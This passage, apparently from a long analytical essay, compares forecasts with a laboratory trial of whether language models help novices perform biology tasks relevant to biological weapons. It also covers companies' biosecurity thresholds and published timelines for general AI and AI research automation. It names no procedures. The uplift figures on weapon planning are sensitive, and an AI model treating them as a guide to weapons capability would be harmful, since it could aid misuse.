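| Biosecurity experts | 30 | Between the other groups | Between the other groups |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Active Site's researchers also overestimated success rates. After consulting experts and running pilot tests, they planned the size of the trial assuming rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them.

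The overall forecast of a 12% success rate for the internet-only group was reasonable. At that rate, five or fewer of the 76 people would succeed about 9% of the time. The 27% forecast for people with language models was clearly too high. At that rate, four or fewer of the 77 people would succeed about one time in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, this would happen only about one time in 280.

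However, the trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because with so few successes it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks after the trial and estimated that language models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with models got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Forecasters who expected a big increase in completed work were wrong, but those who expected a modest benefit may have been right.

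### Which forecasters came closest

Superforecasters had the most accurate medians for both groups, and virologists the least accurate. But the samples were small, and Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the experts, or between virologists and everyone else. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the ranking of the three groups stayed the same more than 75% of the time.

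Individual scores are somewhat stronger evidence against the virologists. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If profession made no difference, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that none of the 17 virologists made the top 15. But the choice of 15 was arbitrary, and one surprising trial result can affect many answers at once.

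The ranking also depends on how we measure uplift. The ratio of the superforecasters' medians implies that language models would double the success rate, while the virologists' ratio implies an increase of a third. For the core tasks, Hong and colleagues' combined analysis gives a best estimate of 1.32, almost exactly the virologists' figure. The virologists overestimated how easy the work would be for any novice, which made both their forecasts too high but barely affected the ratio between them. The estimate's credible interval runs from 0.69 to 2.35, so it is too imprecise to prove them right about uplift. A ratio of medians also doesn't necessarily match what any one person expected. Still, a planner who wants to know what AI adds needs a different forecast from a planner who wants to know how many novices will succeed.

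The superforecasters did well here, but in the 2022 tournament they underestimated AI benchmark scores by more than the domain experts did. A general tendency to expect less from new technology could explain both results. It would have made their forecasts more accurate for a laboratory trial where almost everyone failed, and less accurate for benchmarks where scores rose quickly. Neither result shows that superforecasters are better or worse calibrated about AI in general.

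### Why high test scores didn't mean successful novices

Participants in the trial had access to o3, the model that had matched the virologists, and to Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. They also had GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks.

Several other studies found larger effects when people worked at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions and computer tasks as those without. In a test by Anthropic, people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it.

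| What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Virology test | o3 got 43.8% right, while virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialties |
| Novices on biology tasks at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with language models |
| Plans made with Claude Opus 4 | Scores 2.53 times as high |
| A typical task in the laboratory trial | Success rate 1.42 times as high, with wide uncertainty |
| All three core tasks in the laboratory trial | 5.2% succeeded with language models, 6.6% without |

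Hong and colleagues suggest that novices struggled to use the models well. Experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language. They can also spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, which a novice may be unable to do. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because their novices with language models still did worse than the models alone. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image to a model.

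Laboratory work also requires manual skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with access to language models came to think less of them, while participants without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Like the participants without access, the forecasters who overestimated uplift had to judge the models' usefulness without trying them on the tasks.

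The trial is limited evidence about weapons. It supplied the materials and simplified some steps, which made the work easier than a real attempt. But the participants were beginners with limited time, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. Later models may also help more. In 2026 Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario with access to its models, against 0.37 with only the internet. None of those plans was fully workable, and the exercise did not test the practical work that stopped most of the novices.

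Anthropic also activated ASL-3 before its planning exercise called for it, because it couldn't rule out the risk. The company had set a fivefold improvement as the level of concern, about twice what it measured with Claude Opus 4. That threshold was hard to interpret because, as Ånestrand notes, citing Epoch AI, people without the model scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%.

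A forecaster's good record on one of these three measures is weak evidence that they are calibrated on the others. Someone who expected AI to be impressive by every measure would have looked well informed about the virology test and OpenAI's rating but not about the laboratory trial, and the reverse is true of someone who expected it to disappoint by every measure. To do well on all three, a forecaster needed to expect high test scores and cautious companies but little practical help for novices.

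### What the trial did to forecasts of an outbreak

Before they knew the trial's results, the 77 forecasters gave a median probability of 0.3% that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, whether deliberately or by accident. Parry and colleagues defined a major outbreak as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, after learning the results, 65 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

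The forecasters' median probability of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found instead that 25% of people with language models succeeded and only 5% of those without them did. But they don't expect such a result soon. They forecast that 7% of people with language models would succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

Half of the forecasts for 2026 fell between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters agreed closely, but the result is harder to predict than that narrow range suggests. In a group of 77 people, a success rate in that range requires exactly five successes, which would happen only about 18% of the time even if the true rate were 7%. The forecasters had also seen one another's earlier answers, so they didn't reach this agreement independently.

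These surveys also raise doubts about the earlier experts' conditional forecasts. In the first study, experts said that the annual risk of an epidemic would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. AI had met that condition by the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, but the median forecast was still 0.3%. Part of the difference may be that superforecasters, who had given only 0.7% in the first study, made up a larger share of the later group. The experts may also have assumed that a model able to match the virologists could also guide a novice through laboratory work. If so, the score alone didn't justify the increase they had predicted.

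### Ånestrand's dates and the platforms' dates

In his post, Ånestrand thought AI could already help experts obtain and use known biological weapons, and he gave dates for three further biological capabilities. The forecasting platforms asked when companies would report that their AI had reached similar levels.

| Capability | Ånestrand's median | Nearest platform forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
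| Helping novices obtain and use known weapons | Late 2025 | OpenAI reports High: 14 April 2026 | 1 |
| Helping experts develop new weapons | Late 2026 | OpenAI reports Critical: 16 August 2027 | 1 |
| | | Anthropic reports CBRN-4: 16 October 2027 | 3 |
| Helping novices develop new weapons | Early 2028 | None | |

The OpenAI dates come from Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the* (2025), and the CBRN-4 date comes from Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025). OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High about two weeks after the first of these questions opened, nine months before the date given by the only forecaster. A similar question about Google, Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), also had one forecaster, whose date was after June 2036. Because so few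 people answered, these are individual forecasts, even though they appear on a crowd platform.

A thinly traded market, *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, gave a 50% chance that Anthropic would reach ASL-4 before the first half of 2028, but only a 48% chance that it would do so before the second half. These can't both be right, because the later deadline includes all the time before the earlier one. Traders in a busy market would have quickly corrected this. The market's median is also slightly later than the Metaculus date for CBRN-4, even though reaching CBRN-4 would normally put a model at ASL-4.

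Ånestrand lists several platform forecasts in footnotes and marks some as having few forecasters, but he gives no reasons for departing from them. The closest he comes to a comparison is noting that his late-2025 date matches the *AI 2027* scenario. His dates are therefore better read as an independent estimate.

The accuracy of Ånestrand's first date, late 2025, depends heavily on the measure. He knew that OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High, but he thought real help for novices was still a few months away. His date was slightly late if judged by the declaration in July, but would be about right if judged by Epoch AI's view of GPT-5.2. The laboratory evidence points to a much later date. One of his signs that AI had reached this threshold was that it could help 10% of non-experts make an influenza virus. Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought success in that task would closely track success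 in Active Site's trial, where they expected people with language models to reach 11% only in 2030.

Ånestrand arrived at late 2026 by extrapolating METR's time horizon for software tasks. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every four months, so he expected the 50% horizon to reach eight hours by around April 2026. The 80% horizon is typically about a quarter as long, so it would need two more doublings and reach eight hours around December. He thought a model that could complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time could give experts substantial help with new research.

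Mythos's 80% horizon of about three hours in May 2026 was slightly ahead of Ånestrand's schedule. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in late October. But Ånestrand calls software tasks a very weak proxy for biological risk. The laboratory trial also found a large gap between answering questions and helping people do practical work, which is another reason for caution.

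Ånestrand's date is about a year earlier than the Metaculus forecast for CBRN-4, but both could be right. AI might be able to help experts develop new weapons in late 2026, and Anthropic might not report it until October 2027. The company could also declare the threshold reached early, as a precaution. The Metaculus question may be difficult to score because Anthropic no longer uses CBRN-4. Even if the company declares the successor threshold reached in 2027, that won't show whether AI gained the capability that year or by late 2026, as Ånestrand predicted.

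## Forecasts of distant AI timelines

No forecast of general AI has resolved, and some of the predicted dates are decades away. Crowds and individuals also disagree more about general AI than about nearer questions. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert predicted that AI would outperform most professionals in 2050. In November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI that could replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

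### The latest forecasts

Metaculus's question on general AI, which has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts, defines the milestone by four conditions, including robotic skills. In February 2026 the community gave it a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists about a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

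The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones, including these three:

- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI ("top-expert AI" below): AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

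In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for Automated Coder. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shifted the focus to AI researchers and top-expert AI, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

| Forecasters | Milestone | Date of forecast | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | General AI, with robotics | February 2026 | 2033 | |
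| LEAP experts | Most panellists agree that general AI exists | April–May 2026 | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Most panellists agree that general AI exists | April–May 2026 | 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo, Halstead, Lifland | Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027, January 2029, January 2030 | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
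| AI Futures Project | Top-expert AI | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

Several of these dates look earlier than they are because they are conditional. The median LEAP expert gave only an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, and the median date of 2050 assumes that it does. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore 40% (80% of 50%). The experts' 75% chance by 2065 similarly becomes 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people.

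The AI Futures Project's condition works the same way. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI development, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would push it past that date. Their overall forecast that the milestone will arrive by then is 40%.

### How much of the disagreement comes from definitions

The wording of a question alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey, thousands of AI researchers gave a median 25% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by the early 2030s, and a 50% chance by 2047. When asked when AI could automate every occupation, they gave a 20% chance by 2079. 80,000 Hours finds the gap hard to explain, since occupations are made up of tasks.

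Forecasters also disagree when they use the same definition. Using Metaculus's four conditions, 33 superforecasters in 2022 gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a very strong record who follow AI closely, gave it about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and accounts for some of the difference, because Samotsvety's own dates were considerably later in 2022.

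Differences in definition can't explain why LEAP's dates are so late. Metaculus requires robotic skills and LEAP doesn't, which should make LEAP's milestone arrive sooner, yet LEAP's median is 17 years later. This comparison is imperfect because Metaculus leaves out long independent projects and new scientific insight. The AI Futures Project forecasts an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything. Such an AI would also outperform the 90th-percentile professional, so LEAP's level of ability should come first. LEAP adds conditions on cost, commercial release and majority agreement, but they would have to take about 20 years to meet to explain the gap, so most of it is a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

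Definitions matter more between the AI Futures Project's own milestones. In January 2026 Lifland's median was early 2032 for Automated Coder and January 2035 for top-expert AI, so confusing the two would misstate his forecast by about three years.

### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The model simulates the growth of effective compute until it reaches the level that Automated Coder requires. As AI improves in the simulation, it speeds up research, which makes effective compute grow faster. Each author supplies a range for every uncertain quantity. The model runs many times with values from those ranges, and the spread of arrival dates is the forecast.

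The difficult step is estimating how much effective compute Automated Coder requires. The original model used METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon would let a company dismiss its programmers. The August update added two alternative measures: the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. It gives uplift the most weight because the value that would correspond to full automation is clearer for uplift than for the other measures.

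The AI Futures Project explains the method with a simpler version that needs three numbers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors extrapolate the uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is $u_0$ today and $u_{AC}$ at Automated Coder, and the doubling time is $d$, the time remaining is

$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

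Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. The table changes one number at a time to another value that the authors discuss.

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Arrival date |
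|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 4, from an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic staff surveys | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 at Automated Coder, the full model's median | September 2028 |

The dates span only 20 months, although today's uplift is very uncertain. This narrow range depends on assuming steady doubling, which is harder to check than any single number. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, which found uplifts of 1.25 and 4, after a correction for an unusually strong model. But the lower figure was a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the higher a geometric mean, so part of the rise may come from comparing different statistics and different people.

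### Where the authors depart from the model

None of the three authors simply adopts the model's output.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of Automated Coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland moves the date later, mainly because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes. He also thinks it treats data too simply by assuming that training data improve in step with algorithms. Data could slow AI progress where companies can't rely on AI-generated material.

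Lifland had made a similar adjustment to the model behind *AI 2027*. That model's forecast for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than Automated Coder, was December 2028, while his own median was 2030. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, and he adjusted the new model by less because the team had tested it more thoroughly. Three months later he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. A company that can do without human researchers presumably doesn't need human programmers either, so by then the old model's December 2028 looked too late. The milestone hasn't arrived, so we can't tell from this episode whether adjusting for unknown errors improves a forecast.

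Halstead mostly reduces the model's confidence. With his settings, the model gave Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%. One of his reasons is that uplift may grow more slowly once AI's technical skill exceeds its judgement and its alignment with what users want. This adjustment is the opposite of extremizing, and it risks little accuracy. Forecasting 60% instead of 70% raises the expected Brier score by 0.01 if the true chance is 70%, but lowers it by 0.03 if the true chance is 50%.

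Kokotajlo stays closest to the model, but he has already deferred to colleagues in choosing its inputs. His own estimate from the surveys was a doubling time of about three and a half months, but he used five, partly out of respect for Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought it was longer. In the simple version of the model, this moves the date from November 2027 to May 2028. He moved partway towards others' views, as the weighting formula would have him do, but he adjusted an input instead of the final date. Averaging Kokotajlo's date with Lifland's therefore counts part of Lifland's opinion twice.

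After running the full model, Kokotajlo moved the model's date one month earlier because events seemed to be unfolding at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*. He also became slightly more confident because the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate forecasters, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge they may have favoured ones that confirmed their existing views.

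### The revision of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic surprised all of these forecasters. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in August, implied less than a 4% chance of that large a speedup by November.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team expected AI to speed up research less before it could automate coding completely. On METR's evidence, that correction went too far, and the new model underestimated the speedup.

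The authors then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. In the table, "research taste" means skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
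| Keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use information from Anthropic, so an error in that information would affect several dates at once. In the last method, when fewer than one simulation in 25 matches what happened, the matching simulations have settings that had been considered unlikely. Those settings may be right, or the model may omit something important. Attempts to find out which were inconclusive.

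Others who follow the subject closely changed their views less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic of rapid acceleration objected that METR's report "is missing too much" because of Anthropic's redactions. Cotra, who takes short timelines seriously, agreed that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence.

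### A scenario's date and its authors' median

The title *AI 2027* gives the date of a scenario, though many readers took it for a forecast of the most likely outcome overall. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal year, the one he thought most likely. His median had moved to 2028 by publication in April 2025. The other authors' medians ranged from the late 2020s to the early 2030s, and the essay suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

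The mode and median of a forecast can easily differ by years. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 17% in 2028 and 14% in 2029, and spreads the other 49% thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, but the median is 2029, when the total chance of arrival passes 50%.

A forecaster whose median date for general AI is 2030 may still give 2027 a substantial chance. Kokotajlo's move to later dates in November 2025 therefore didn't support Marcus's conclusion, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, that general AI wasn't coming in 2027 and never had been. Within a year, Kokotajlo had returned to 2027.

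### How the dates moved from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, the Metaculus community's median forecast put general AI about 50 years away. By early 2025 the median had fallen to 2031, and over the following year it rose to 2033. The Decoder reported that Metaculus's forecast for a weaker form of general AI moved about 25 years earlier between early 2020 and mid-2023, to January 2026. Published AI researchers also shortened their median forecast for AI outperforming people at every task, by 13 years between 2022 and 2023.

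Lifland has moved his forecast both earlier and later. His median for top-expert AI was 2032 in December 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. It moved to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the team's model, and to 2035 in November. During 2026, he and Kokotajlo both moved their forecasts earlier.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
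| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. New models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizons, so both men shortened their estimates of the horizons' doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for Automated Coder from three years to one.

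LEAP's panel also shifted, but by less. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in mid-2025 and spring 2026 how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups narrowed by about half.

### What a run of revisions in one direction shows

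A forecast should already allow for expected news, such as the next model release, so a calibrated forecaster can't predict which way their revisions will go on average. In symbols, where $p_t$ is the probability at time $t$,

$$E[\,p_{t+1}\mid \text{what the forecaster knows at } t\,]=p_t$$

This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, not to a median date. Suppose a milestone that hasn't yet arrived has a 10% chance of arriving each year. The median arrival date is always about 6.6 years away, so it moves a year later with every year of waiting, even if the forecaster has made no mistake. This effect alone could account for about one year of the Metaculus community's two-year move to later dates between early 2025 and early 2026, but it can't explain a series of moves to earlier dates.

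Three revisions in the same direction, such as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's in 2026, are weak evidence of a bias. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. A calibrated forecaster can also produce longer runs, because revisions needn't be the same size. For example, a forecaster might have a 90% chance of lowering a probability by one point and a 10% chance of raising it by nine. Eight cuts in a row would then happen 43% of the time.

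The Metaculus community's median forecast fell by nearly 40 years between 2020 and 2025, which is harder to excuse but is still only one case. Forecasters might have learned gradually that larger language models kept improving, and each piece of news might have surprised them. The crowd's membership also changed over the period, so the median could have moved without anybody changing their mind. To show that the crowd was slow, a critic needs to identify evidence that forecasters had at the time and failed to use.

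Zvi makes that charge about the reaction to METR's report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months, so he thinks many people were correcting an earlier failure to update. Resolved questions offer some support. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most LEAP forecasts, but it had reached 94% by September 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd says he chose a figure between the older, slower trend and the faster one since 2024, and gave too little weight to further acceleration. Anyone who did the same would have kept revising their forecasts in one direction as long as the faster trend continued.

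Still, a reader shouldn't subtract years from a forecast just because the last few revisions made it earlier. Someone who tried this in April 2025 would have seen Metaculus's forecast date slip by two years and Lifland's by four. Extrapolating those delays would then have been wrong throughout 2026.

Forecasters can also overreact, changing their minds too much in both directions. For a calibrated forecaster, the squared changes in the probability of an event add up, on average, to the uncertainty that those changes removed:

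$$E\left[\sum_{t}(p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right]=p_0(1-p_0)-E[\,p_T(1-p_T)\,]$$

Here $p_0$ is the first forecast and $p_T$ the last. Starting from 30%, the squared changes should add up to no more than 0.21 on average, even if the question resolves. If a forecaster goes from 30% to 60% and back, twice, the sum is 0.36, and the forecaster is no more certain than at the start. Lifland's moves from 2031 to 2035 and back to the late 2020s might fail this test, but checking would require his probability for one fixed deadline at each update.

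In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project says it expects its uncertainty to fall on average as data arrive. It adds that evidence for a later date could increase its uncertainty by spreading the probability over more years.

### Whether short-run accuracy shows whom to trust

In the 2022 tournament, there was no sign that the best short-term forecasters agreed about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero.

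The result doesn't rule out a modest correlation between forecasting skill and long-run views. Short-run scores depend heavily on luck, which can hide such a correlation. If skill explains a fifth of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.13. With 169 participants, a correlation usually has to exceed about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. The long-run questions were also about risk, and two people can expect general AI in the same year but disagree about how dangerous it will be.

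The AI 2025 survey compared forecasters with short and long timelines more directly. Epoch AI split respondents by whether they expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 or only later. On the benchmark questions, the short-timeline group averaged a score of −0.014 and the long-timeline group +0.059. Scores on the leaderboard ranged from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 39% of the time (p = 0.39). The data are compatible with a small advantage for either group.

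People with short timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but another year of benchmark results won't settle what the scores imply about general AI. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research are more useful for that. METR's estimate supports the people who expected rapid acceleration over those who didn't, though hardly anyone gave that result a high probability.

Todd, looking at 18 months of results, reaches a different conclusion about whom to trust. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that a reader would have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18. This correction is useful for near-term claims, but it comes from a single period of fast progress, when any optimist would have looked well informed.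 The leaders also had commercial reasons for optimism throughout.

### Questions that a panel's opinion settles

LEAP's question on general AI will resolve by a vote of its panellists, who also forecast the outcome. If AI meets the definition in 2035 but most panellists don't agree that it has until 2040, the correct answer is 2040. This method lets forecasters address a milestone that no single test can measure, but it adds uncertainty about how people will read the definition and who will be on the panel. LEAP is due to run only until 2028, so anyone who forecasts 2050 is predicting the verdict of a panel that may not exist by then.

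The 2022 tournament had a narrower version, a question that depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that general AI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%. One person's judgement is easier to obtain than a panel's, but forecasters then need to predict how Bostrom will use the term.

Both questions ask for a probability, so they can at least test calibration once they resolve. LEAP's early question about scenarios for 2030 can't be used this way, because it asked what share of the panel would vote for each scenario as the closest to reality. The launch report originally gave 23% as the experts' probability of the rapid scenario, but was later corrected. One critic pointed out that the closest scenario may still not match reality well, and that a share of votes isn't a probability.

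The second error can be large. For example, one panellist might be certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, too few for it to win a three-way vote. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first gives a rapid result no chance of winning and the second gives it a 23% chance.

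### The case that no crowd has a record at this range

Sceptics can accept that crowds forecast elections well and still ignore a crowd's date for general AI, because that date is much further away. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could judge them 60 days ahead. A forecast for 2050 covers a period about 30 times as long as those 300 days. 80,000 Hours raises the same doubt about every group of skilled forecasters it reviews, and adds that AI researchers have no particular training in forecasting. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, which will test forecasts made eight years ahead.

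AI forecasters don't fill the gap yet. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that nobody knows how well their accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to unusual ones. AI systems from about a year before that report did significantly worse on conditional questions, which is how the AI Futures Project states its dates.

The lack of a track record counts against individuals as much as against crowds. It justifies wide ranges but doesn't support any particular date. Naam offers evidence for later dates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than in *AI 2027*. The data are valuable because they come from actual work, but they include little from Anthropic,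 where METR found the acceleration. Progress may differ between the companies, or benchmark scores may be rising faster than usefulness at all three companies.

When forecasters publish whole distributions, their forecasts can be partly tested before the distant dates arrive. In August, Kokotajlo gave Automated Coder a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, and Lifland gave it about 50%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the outcome will favour Lifland's August forecast by roughly five to one. Arrival before 2028 would favour Kokotajlo's. But both forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so neither could be scored if there were a deliberate slowdown, which both forecasters called for in November.
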